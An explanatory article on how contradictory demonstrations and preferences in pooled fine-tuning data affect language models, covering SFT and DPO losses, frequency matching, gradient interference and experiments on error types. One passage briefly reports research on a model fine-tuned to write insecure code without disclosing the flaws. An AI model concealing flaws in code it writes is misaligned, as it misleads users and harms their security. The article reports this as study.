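# Conflicting supervision in mixed training data: what it does to language models and which training methods handle it

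## Background: how models are fine-tuned and how training data can disagree

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, developers train it to predict a very large body of general text. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples that show how it should respond to requests. Most developers pool these examples from several sources, including human writers' answers, other models' outputs and many annotators' judgements, which often differ on what makes a good response. The result is conflicting supervision, where some examples push the model towards behaviour that other examples push it away from. For instance, *When Inverse Data Outperforms* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty of training its models on forward and backward reasoning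 together to "conflicting supervision signals".

### Supervised fine-tuning

The simplest kind of training example is a demonstration, a prompt paired with a response that the model should reproduce. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of those responses. Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026), in *WildTrace*, a benchmark for detecting training data, give its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as an average over the dataset:

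$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(q,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of demonstrations in it, $q$ is a prompt, and $y$ is its response, which has $N$ tokens. The token at position $t$ is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the response tokens before it. The model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token given the prompt and the earlier response tokens. A target token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.30. Training computes the gradient, a vector of the rates at which the loss changes as each parameter increases, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

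The formula includes the prompt and the response but not who wrote the response. A model can therefore distinguish sources only through a cue, which is a feature of the prompt that correlates with one kind of demonstration.

Much fine-tuning data now comes from other models. The model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. *Olmo 3* (2025) used two teachers for the reasoning model in its open model family. QwQ-32B wrote most of the math and code responses, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chat and safety responses. Both teachers produce reasoning traces, which are the written steps before a final answer. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408.

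A student model can also generate its own training text. Its attempts at a problem, scored by a teacher, are on-policy data, while solutions the teacher writes for it to imitate are off-policy data. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) makes the same distinction, based on which model generates the text. Ordinary SFT on a teacher's traces is off-policy, so the student may have to reproduce sentences it would rarely write.

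### Direct preference optimization

A preference pair consists of a prompt $q$ and two responses, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. The margin is the difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives them:

$$m_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y^+\mid q) - \log \pi_\theta(y^-\mid q)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid q)$ is the probability of a whole response, the product of its token probabilities. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares this margin with $m_{\text{ref}}$, the margin of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a copy that stays fixed throughout training. The loss is

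$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(q,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now a dataset of preference pairs. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

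At the start of training the two models are usually identical, so their margins are equal and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, widening the margin by 20 lowers the loss to about 0.13. Because the loss depends only on the margin, it can fall even when the better response becomes less likely, as long as the log-probability of the worse one falls by more.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the formula from an older and more laborious procedure, in which developers fit a separate reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to earn high rewards. The derivation starts from the assumption that every response has a hidden score $r(q,y)$, and that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(q,y^+) - r(q,y^-))$. Suppose training maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times a penalty for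 drifting from the reference model. The best possible model then satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\, e^{r(q,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(q)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives $r(q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)} + \beta \log Z(q)$. Computing $Z(q)$ would mean summing over every possible response, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Grouping the remaining terms by model gives $\beta\,(m_\theta - m_{\text{ref}})$, and with it the DPO loss, in which the language model's own probabilities take the place of a reward model.

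The gradient of this loss raises the probability of $y^+$, lowers that of $y^-$, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The loss also keeps the starting assumption that each response has a single score, so that score has to represent all annotators, even if they judge by different standards.

### Why developers run one after the other

The standard pipeline is SFT on a pooled dataset, followed by DPO or a similar preference stage. SFT comes first partly because, in the original recipe, the SFT model generates the responses that annotators compare and then serves as the reference model. When no SFT model was available, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a substitute on the preferred responses alone, which is itself a round of SFT. They also point out that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one.

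Imitation has another limit, which they illustrate with a misconception that half the population holds. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers. Training on demonstrations alone can't mark a response as one to avoid, which a preference pair does. *Olmo 3* adds a newer argument for the second stage, that a response no longer worth imitating can still be useful when paired with a clearly worse one, because the model learns from the contrast between them.

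Many current recipes add reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses and training reinforces those that score well, often on an automatic check of the answer. The developers of Olmo 3 and of the open model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. Other recipes leave out DPO, such as the one in *Rufus-Air* (2026), which goes from SFT straight to seven stages of reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the usual order as imitation to establish form, then reinforcement to improve judgement. It notes that DeepSeek-R1's developers went through this cycle twice, using the reinforced model's best outputs as new demonstrations. SFT comes early in all of these recipes, so whatever a pooled dataset does to the model during SFT becomes the starting point for the later stages.

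### How the sources disagree

Style is the most visible difference, and some of it comes from the teacher models. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes the traces of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models as concise and those of DeepSeek-R1 as generally more detailed. Developers also mix styles deliberately, as in *NaturalThoughts* (2025), where researchers combined demonstrations that contain a full reasoning trace with others that contain only the teacher's final answer. A model can also train on the two styles in sequence. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the general-purpose version of Olmo 3 starts from a model trained on about 2.3 million long traces, then trains on about 2.2 million examples without traces, drawn from several sources.

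Demonstrations can also differ in the direction of their reasoning. A physics problem may give the temperature of a gas and ask for the average kinetic energy of its molecules, or give the energy and ask for the temperature. Both use the same equation, but the first solution goes from the premises to the result, while the second goes from the result back to what must have produced it.

Preference data can also conflict. If a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, one annotator may prefer a complete list because it helps people avoid accidents, while another may prefer a short warning because the list could also help someone cause harm deliberately. Such disagreements are common in safety data. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared language models acting as annotators on BeaverTails, a collection of safety judgements, and found that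 any two of them gave conflicting labels to between 10 and 20% of the samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports repeatedly encountering pairs so ambiguous or subjective that even trained annotators struggled to choose.

A single annotator's standards can also conflict. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) define a preference conflict as a pair in which one response scores higher on a single aspect, such as helpfulness, but lower overall. They found explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of the samples in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and attribute them mainly to poor data quality. That explanation may be right for careless labels, but it does not fit the question about cleaners, on which two careful annotators could disagree indefinitely.

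### Direct conflict and interference

Any of these disagreements can reach a model in two ways. One is direct conflict, in which the same prompt, or prompts the model cannot tell apart, come with incompatible targets. For example, one demonstration might answer "What is 17 × 24?" starting with several lines of working, while another gives only "408". The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so no model can make both of these responses nearly certain, however large it is or however long it is trained.

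Interference arises between different prompts whose targets are compatible, such as the two gas problems. A model can in principle answer both correctly, since the prompts show which quantity to find. But both answers depend on the same parameters, so an adjustment that improves one can worsen the other. *Decomposing the Basic Abilities of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the neurons active on one task are also active on other tasks.

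Two responses to the same prompt conflict only if a user or developer who wants one would count the other as a failure. The Olmo 3 developers repeated some mathematics prompts up to 16 times with different solutions, but a model that spreads its probability over 16 sound solutions is still behaving well. How easily a model can tell two prompts apart also varies. Adding "answer briefly" to one copy of the multiplication question turns a direct conflict into two distinguishable prompts, if the model learns to use the cue. In Olmo 3's reasoning data, the topic partly serves as a cue, because the two teachers mostly wrote about different subjects.

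Both situations can cause gradient conflict during training. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the gradients of the loss on two examples. A small step that lowers the first loss changes the parameters by $-\alpha g_1$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. This changes the second loss by approximately $-\alpha\, g_1 \cdot g_2$ (*Recon*, 2023), so the second loss rises if the inner product is negative. For example, in a model with two parameters, the gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$ have an inner product of $-6 + 1 = -5$, so a step of size 0.01 for the first example raises the loss on the second by about 0.05.

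*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) uses the word interference whenever the gradients of two examples have a negative inner product, so the term covers both situations. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the narrower sense. It compares two prompts using the gradients of the model's chance of solving each, and calls interference negative when improving the model on one prompt tends to make it worse on the other.

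A small calculation shows why the two situations need separate names. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the model gives A probability $p$. Let $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of A, and let $\nabla z$ be its gradient with respect to the parameters. A demonstration of A has the loss gradient $-(1-p)\nabla z$, and a demonstration of B has $p\,\nabla z$. These gradients point in exactly opposite directions whenever $0 < p < 1$, so the two demonstrations oppose each other throughout training. Under interference, the sign of the inner product between two examples' gradients depends on the current parameters. The examples may oppose each other early in training and stop doing so later, and some setting of the parameters may fit both.

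The remedies differ accordingly. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) proposed removing from one gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

With the numbers above, $(3, 1)$ becomes $(1, 2)$. Its inner product with $(-2, 1)$ is zero, so to a first approximation the model can now improve on the first example without getting worse on the second. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies this operation only to the gradient for a user's task, removing the component that opposes the gradient for safe behaviour. For the A-or-B prompt, the same formula returns zero because the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the model learns nothing from either example.

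With a direct conflict, the developer must therefore keep one source and drop the other, add a cue that distinguishes them, or accept a model that sometimes does one thing and sometimes the other. Interference leaves more options, since both sets of targets are worth keeping and the developer can change how the examples share parameters, for instance by training a separate copy of the model on each domain. But Riemer and colleagues point out that shared parameters also allow training on one example to improve performance on another, so reducing the overlap reduces the potential for both interference and improvement.

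Measured gradient conflict is weak evidence of harm. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) found that such conflict correlates poorly with the performance of networks trained on several tasks.

### Poor results without disagreement

A mixture can also do badly for reasons unrelated to disagreement between its sources. One source may supply far more training text than another. For example, if a mixture contains a thousand traces of 8,000 tokens each and a thousand answers of 200 tokens each, the traces hold about 98% of the tokens. A source may also contain mistakes or teach something that the model lacks the background to learn.

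*Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons models still get some demonstrations wrong after training on them into five causes. Only one, contradictory labels on similar inputs within the dataset, is disagreement between sources. The others are knowledge missing from the pretrained model, conflict with something it learned in pretraining, forgetting early examples as training continues on later ones, and too little training on rare or complicated patterns.

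Their checks show how these causes can be distinguished. To find missing knowledge, they question the model before fine-tuning. To find forgetting, they reverse the order of the datasets and see whether the failures move. For contradictory labels, they search for similar inputs with different answers and put those examples in separate training batches. Each cause also has its own treatment, and if a treatment helps, they take that as evidence for the cause it targets. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since reorganising the batches could also help for other reasons.

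When a model trained on a mixture does worse than a model trained on one of its parts, disagreement in the data may not be the cause. Besides introducing disagreement, mixing changes the amount of data, the share of each source and often the number of training steps. To attribute the worse performance to disagreement, a researcher needs a comparison mixture that matches the first on all three but contains no disagreement.

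## What a model learns when demonstrations contradict each other

When one prompt comes with incompatible responses, the model with the lowest SFT loss gives each response a probability equal to its share of the demonstrations. Suppose a dataset contains the same prompt 100 times, with response A in 70 demonstrations and response B in 30. If the model gives A probability $p$ and B the remaining $1-p$, the average loss per demonstration is

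$$L(p) = -0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve, $-\frac{0.7}{p} + \frac{0.3}{1-p}$, is zero only at $p = 0.7$, where the loss is 0.611 nats (the unit for losses that use natural logarithms). More confidence in A raises the loss. At $p = 0.99$, the loss is close to zero on each of the 70 demonstrations of A but 4.61 on each demonstration of B, so the average rises to 1.39.

The opposing gradients described earlier lead to the same result. The 70 demonstrations of A contribute $-70(1-p)\nabla z$ and the 30 of B contribute $30p\,\nabla z$, where $z$ is again the log-odds of A. These sum to $(100p - 70)\nabla z$, which is zero at $p = 0.7$ because the demonstrations of A and B still push the model in opposite directions but with equal total force.

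The result holds for any number of responses. If response $i$ makes up a share $f_i$ of a prompt's demonstrations and the model gives it probability $p_i$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_i f_i \log p_i = -\sum_i f_i \log f_i + \sum_i f_i \log\frac{f_i}{p_i}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the shares, which depends only on the data. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares. It is never negative, and it is zero only when every $p_i$ equals $f_i$. Contradictory data therefore set a floor on the loss that more parameters and training steps can't lower, so a loss that levels off well above zero doesn't prove that the model needs more training. The formula also has no term for quality, so if B were the correct answer and A a common mistake, the optimum would still be 0.7 and 0.3.

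The answers users see also depend on how the developer samples from the model. Most systems have a temperature setting $T$, which raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At $T = 1$ the model answers A 70% of the time. Setting $T = 0.5$ squares the probabilities, so A's share rises to $0.49/(0.49 + 0.09)$, or about 84%. At $T = 0.25$ it is about 97%, and as $T$ approaches zero it approaches 100%. Always choosing the most probable option is called greedy decoding. A low temperature can therefore hide the smaller source almost completely, even though the model still gives that source's answer a probability of 30% before the temperature is applied.

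This calculation treats A and B as two fixed texts that differ from the first token. In practice, systems apply the temperature to one token at a time, and sources vary their wording. A low temperature therefore favours the most common wording, which may not belong to the most common answer. Suppose the 70 demonstrations of A use seven different openings, each used ten times, while all 30 of B open the same way. At $T = 0.5$, A's share falls from 0.7 to $0.07/(0.07 + 0.09)$, about 0.44, and greedy decoding always produces B.

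### How closely trained models match the frequencies

Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, tested a simple case on pretrained models. They generated short biographies of fictional people and gave 1,000 of these people a second biography, identical except for one contradictory fact, such as the university the person attended. They then continued training four models on these texts, together with biographies of 1,000 people that contained no contradiction. Afterwards, they gave each model a sentence about a disputed fact to complete. These are the average probabilities of the two answers:

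| Model | First fact | Second fact | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The two facts appeared equally often, and all four models give them nearly equal probabilities. But the models give 16 to 31% of the probability to answers that neither biography contains. Pham and colleagues also decoded a prediction from each layer of GPT-2 XL and compared these predictions with those of a copy trained without the contradictions. Confidence rose at the same pace in both models through the middle layers. It diverged only at layer 40, among the last few, where it kept rising in the copy but fell in the model trained on contradictions.

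Some of the stray probability may come from a general difficulty that Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) describe in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. They study how well a network can learn a distribution in which $k$ next tokens are equally likely, as $k$ grows. Much of their analysis concerns a language model's last layer, which turns an internal representation of the text, a list of $h$ numbers, into probabilities for a vocabulary of $d$ tokens. The number of such distributions this layer can store is roughly proportional to $hd/k$, so a text with two possible continuations takes about twice the capacity of a text with one. Early learning is also slower, at a rate proportional to $1/k$, because each correct token appears less often. Each training example shows only one of the possible tokens, so the examples pull the model in slightly different directions, which leaves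 an error proportional to $(k-1)/k$. This error is zero when $k = 1$.

Zucchet and colleagues confirmed the pattern in small transformers (the standard architecture for language models) trained on text with known word statistics. Among contexts that appeared equally often, the models made larger errors on those with a larger number of plausible next words, and they assigned the missing probability to words that never followed those contexts in the data. A comparison of the 1-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models showed the same trend less clearly. In that comparison, the larger model's predictions substituted for the true distribution, which is unknown.

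For a clean 70/30 split, the penalty should be small. The effective number of options, which Zucchet and colleagues define as the exponential of the entropy, is $e^{0.611}$, or about 1.84. This number grows when the sources also vary in wording. Zucchet and colleagues expect fine-tuning on data very unlike the pretraining text to remain particularly susceptible to the problem, although they did not test this.

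### Switching between whole responses

A model that matches frequencies usually gives a response in one source's manner or the other's, and seldom a blend of the two. Let A and B now be two sources, each with many possible responses, which supply 70% and 30% of the demonstrations for a prompt. The best achievable model averages their distributions over complete responses:

$$\pi(y \mid q) = 0.7\,\pi_A(y \mid q) + 0.3\,\pi_B(y \mid q)$$

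The model writes one token at a time, so what matters is the next token given the ones already written. Dividing the probability of the text including the next token by the probability of the text before it gives

$$\pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) = w\,\pi_A(y_t \mid q, y_{<t}) + (1-w)\,\pi_B(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

$$w = \frac{0.7\,\pi_A(y_{<t} \mid q)}{0.7\,\pi_A(y_{<t} \mid q) + 0.3\,\pi_B(y_{<t} \mid q)}$$

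The weight $w$ is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that source A wrote the words so far. Suppose 40% of A's responses open with "First" and only 10% of B's do. Once the model has written "First", its weight on A rises from 0.7 to $0.28/(0.28 + 0.03)$, or about 0.90. A second such clue raises it to about 0.97. If the opening is instead four times as likely under B as under A, the weight on A falls to about 0.37, and a second such clue lowers it to about 0.13. Within a few words, one source usually has most of the weight, and the rest of the response follows that source. If half the demonstrations answer in Spanish and half in French, the first word normally determines the language of the whole response.

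If a model ignored its own earlier words and chose between the sources afresh at each of ten points in a response, with probability 0.7 for A each time, only about 3% of its responses would follow A throughout. Nearly all the others would be mixtures that neither source ever wrote, so its loss would be higher than that of a model that takes its earlier words into account.

Text that the sources share does not change how much weight the model gives each one. If two teachers begin by restating the problem in the same words, the restatement does not distinguish them, so the model's weighting of the two is unchanged when it starts the first step of the solution.

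*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes an imaginary encyclopedia written by a committee with three types of members, whose beliefs are incompatible. Each article has a single author, and many articles are consistent even though the collection contradicts itself. The experiment trained a small recurrent network to predict the next symbol in 10,000 artificial documents of this kind, each ten symbols long. No document was labeled with its author's type, but a linear classifier could identify the type from the network's internal state. Adjusting that state could make the network write like an author of a chosen type.

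Large models can also switch between positions from one sample to the next. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models 175 short, clear questions, 20 times each, and used another language model to sort the answers into mutually incompatible groups. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of about 1.06 positions per question. The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on narrow datasets. One, which had learned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times who it was, while the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

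Contradictory demonstrations probably did not cause that inconsistency, since each dataset taught a single narrow behaviour. Any conflict was between the fine-tuning data and the model's earlier training. Graham and colleagues restored the original level of consistency in two models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics by mixing ordinary data into the training set, though they ran only a few such trials. The ordinary prompts may have helped by showing where the slant did not apply, in which case adding a second source of data reduced the conflict. The two least consistent models also lost 16 and 20 points on a test of school mathematics, so general damage may have contributed to the inconsistency.

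A model may also learn to link its training data to a person without learning which participant in the conversation that person is, as apparently happened in one case Graham and colleagues studied. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a model on harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and reported that it took on his identity. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was.

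### When disagreement helps

If sources contradict each other because they make different mistakes, a model trained on all of them can do better than any one of them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave the first formal account of this effect, for which they use the word in their title. They assume that several experts label the same kind of prompt, with each label coming from an expert chosen at random. The model that minimises the loss is then the average of the experts:

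$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $k$ is now the number of experts, and $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives response $y$. A model's expected score is the sum of its responses' scores, weighted by their probabilities, so a model that averages the experts gets the average of their scores. If three experts are right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. So at temperature 1, such a model can't score higher than its best expert.

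Lower temperatures remove this limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats every expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if greedy decoding does. Greedy decoding picks the response with the most support across experts, like a vote. They prove that it beats every expert in two cases. In the first, a single expert gives the best response most of the time and a random one otherwise. In the second, each expert is reliable on one part of the subject and guesses elsewhere, so on any question the guesses scatter and the knowledgeable expert's answer gets the most support. Their temperature formula divides the probabilities by $T$, whereas the usual one divides their logarithms, so the two differ at intermediate temperatures, but both approach greedy decoding as $T$ goes to zero.

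A test of the idea used chess models with 50 million parameters, trained to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and another only on games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at a rating of around 1500. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass the players it learned from. The moves in its data were less varied, which fits the theory, since a vote can only remove mistakes that the voters don't share. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the first model, low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions, where a weak player might blunder.

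Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the experiment to language. They built a network of facts about fictional entities and simulated experts who each knew a fixed fraction of those facts, called coverage. For each remaining fact, an expert held a random wrong belief of the right type, such as the wrong country. The experts wrote paragraphs from their own beliefs, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10 million of these paragraphs. With 100 experts and a coverage of 0.2, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

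Counting votes explains why the gain is so large. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts agree on the right answer. If the other 80 are spread over 40 wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about two votes. With only a handful of experts, a wrong answer can easily get as many votes as the right one.

If most experts share a misconception, the majority answer will be wrong. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do well in that case if experts write more often about what they know than about what they don't, because right answers are then more frequent in the data. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own areas, accuracy came close to 100%, even though each expert knew at most 10% of the facts. These results assume that each question has a right answer. When annotators disagree about what makes a response good, voting discards the minority's view without removing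 any error.

### When errors follow a rule

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) compares the effects of random and consistent errors in training data. Krestnikov generated 5,000 mathematics problems, including multi-step arithmetic and equations to solve, and put each into the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the data, the errors were random. In the other, every incorrect solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. Krestnikov then trained transformers with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch.

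To see whether the models preferred correct solutions, Krestnikov listed every incorrect solution that the error generator could have produced for a problem and added up their probabilities. If $W$ is that total and $C$ is the probability of the correct solution, the share for the correct solution is

$$\frac{C}{C + W}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 0.5, since half of the solutions in the data are correct. The more common test compares the correct solution with a single incorrect one and counts how often the correct one gets the higher score. Krestnikov ran both:

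| Model size | Share for correct, random errors | Pairwise wins for correct, random errors | Share for correct, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

When the incorrect solutions contain random errors, only the largest of these models gives correct solutions a higher share of probability than their frequency would predict. The smaller models' shares are low because small models assign some probability to text that never occurred, not because they prefer mistakes. Even after training without any errors, a model with 3.5 million parameters put only 64% on the correct solution to related problems. When the incorrect solutions follow the false rule, models of every size show no preference for the correct solution. Its share falls slightly below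 50% because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to get more probability. On problems where both solutions have the same length, the correct solution's share is between 46.7 and 49.3%.

The pairwise test suggests a much stronger preference because it compares the correct solution with only one wrong solution at a time. Suppose a problem has ten possible wrong solutions and the model has no way to predict which one the data contain. It gives a probability of 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.05 to each wrong one. The correct solution is then ten times as likely as any one wrong solution, but the wrong solutions together still have a probability of 0.5. At 86 million parameters, the correct solutions exceed chance by 9 percentage points on the full share and by 37 on the pairwise test. In another experiment, Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with two, chosen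 at random for each problem. Pairwise wins rose from 47% to 79%, while the full share stayed at about 48%.

An earlier version presented that jump as evidence that models prefer true statements because such statements are easier to compress. Krestnikov withdrew the claim, and the title now refers to an idea the experiments do not confirm.

Greedy decoding is also more accurate when the errors are scattered. At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, while those trained on a false rule solved 35.5%. At 12 million parameters, the figures were 46.7% and 31.7%, even though the full share shows no preference for correct solutions at that size. When the wrong solutions are spread out, the correct one can be the most probable text without gaining any probability overall.

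When errors follow one rule, the models' preference depends largely on how often each solution appears in training. When 60% of solutions were false, the models preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. These pairwise figures are easier to trust because a single rule gives only one false solution per problem. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Models with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 55.6% of pairs, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this result.

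Krestnikov also trained larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters) on errors that looked varied but were partly predictable, because one digit in the problem determined which wrong solution appeared. The share for correct solutions fell to 43–45%, compared with about 55–57% for random errors. The models may have moved towards the predictable mistakes or only become less confident in the correct solution, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The 474-million-parameter model still assigned correct solutions almost twice the probability of the wrong solution selected by the digit.

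Most disagreements in pooled fine-tuning data come from sources that each follow a consistent rule, such as a teacher that always writes long traces or a group of annotators that always prefers short warnings. Unlike independent errors, these habits do not cancel out, so the model learns each one in proportion to how often it appears in the data.

### From small models to fine-tuned ones

The frequency-matching result does not depend on model size, but it assumes that training continues until the loss stops falling, and fine-tuning often ends earlier. Suppose a pretrained model already gives A a probability of 0.95 before it sees the 100 demonstrations, 70 of which give A. The average gradient is proportional to $p - 0.7$, so the updates get smaller as $p$ approaches 0.7, and a short run would leave $p$ between 0.7 and 0.95. The final split therefore depends on pretraining as well as on the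 demonstrations.

Pretraining also gives a model other evidence about which answer is right. Krestnikov's models started from random parameters and had seen no mathematics except the contradictory problems. A large pretrained model has seen a lot of correct arithmetic and might not learn a false rule that these models learned. Krestnikov makes no claims about production models. Abreu and colleagues and Pham and colleagues did start from pretrained models, but their main experiments used invented people and places, which the pretraining data didn't cover. Pham and colleagues could steer a model from one answer to the other by copying internal activations from a model trained without the contradiction, but this worked much less well for facts about real subjects.

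The small experiments are good evidence for the mechanisms, such as scattered errors cancelling out. But a figure such as 59% applies only to the models and data that produced it, and is weak evidence of how strongly a large fine-tuned model would favour correct answers.

### Contradictions in real fine-tuning data

Models still get some demonstrations wrong after training, which Xue and colleagues call the Incomplete Learning Phenomenon. As part of their work on it, they looked for contradictions in ordinary SFT datasets. To find unlearned demonstrations, they turned each demonstration into a multiple-choice question with the original response as the correct option. They counted a demonstration as unlearned if the model chose that option in fewer than a fifth of repeated attempts. Across ten datasets, 15.3% of demonstrations were unlearned.

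They then diagnosed 1,000 of the most severe cases and attributed 14.1% of the unlearned examples to contradictions within the SFT data. Missing knowledge accounted for 18.7%, forgetting for 17.4%, too little training for 14.6%, and conflict with pretraining for 13.2%. These five causes cover 78% of the cases, and the rest have no assigned cause. If the same proportions held for all unlearned examples, contradictions within the data would explain why about 2% of the training set went unlearned.

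Even a model that fit the data perfectly would produce some of those failures. If a response makes up 10% of the demonstrations for a prompt, a model that matches the frequencies will choose it about 10% of the time when the rival response is also an option. The example would then count as unlearned on the test, although no further training could improve it without raising the loss on the other demonstrations.

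How well each treatment works gives a better idea of what kind of conflict was involved. Xue and colleagues pooled question-answering datasets and asked GPT-4 to judge the answers in each contradictory pair. They deleted examples with incorrect answers and used the separate batches described earlier only when both answers were correct. For the model Qwen-7B, accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.8% with deletion alone, to 84.5% with separation alone, and to 85.1% with both. The treatments ranked in the same order for the three other models they tested.

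Deleting an incorrect answer changes how often each answer appears in the data, and so changes the best achievable model. Moving examples to different batches doesn't change these frequencies, so it can't resolve a direct conflict. It can help when two prompts are similar but distinguishable, because the model can then learn each answer with less interference from the other. Separating examples helped more than deleting them in all four models, so much of the contradiction reported in the study was probably interference between prompts with compatible answers.

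## Training on forward and backward reasoning together

A problem and its inverse are similar prompts with compatible answers, so training on both can cause interference but shouldn't cause direct conflict. Deng and colleagues tested such a mixture. They started from s1k, a set of 1,000 problems that earlier researchers had selected for diversity and difficulty, with reasoning traces and answers from DeepSeek-R1. They built a second dataset, r1k, by inverting every problem. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each problem with its final answer and prompted it to turn the answer into a new question and the old question into the new answer. Then they had it solve the new question and write a full trace.

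One forward problem is to find positive integers that satisfy $a^3 + b^4 + c^5 = d^{11}$ and $abc < 10^5$. In the solution, trying powers of two leads to $(128, 32, 16, 4)$, which works because $2^{21} + 2^{20} + 2^{20} = 2^{22} = 4^{11}$. The reverse problem gives these four numbers and a second solution, $(160, 16, 8, 4)$, and the task is to find the equation of the form $a^k + b^m + c^n = d^p$ that both satisfy. The steps in its trace are to write the first four numbers as powers of two, choose $m = 4$ and $n = 5$ to make the second and third terms equal, and then find $k = 3$ and $p = 11$.

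A model can easily tell these two prompts apart. The reverse question states the constraint on $abc$ and then asks for it, which shows a weakness of automatic inversion. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody checked r1k by hand.

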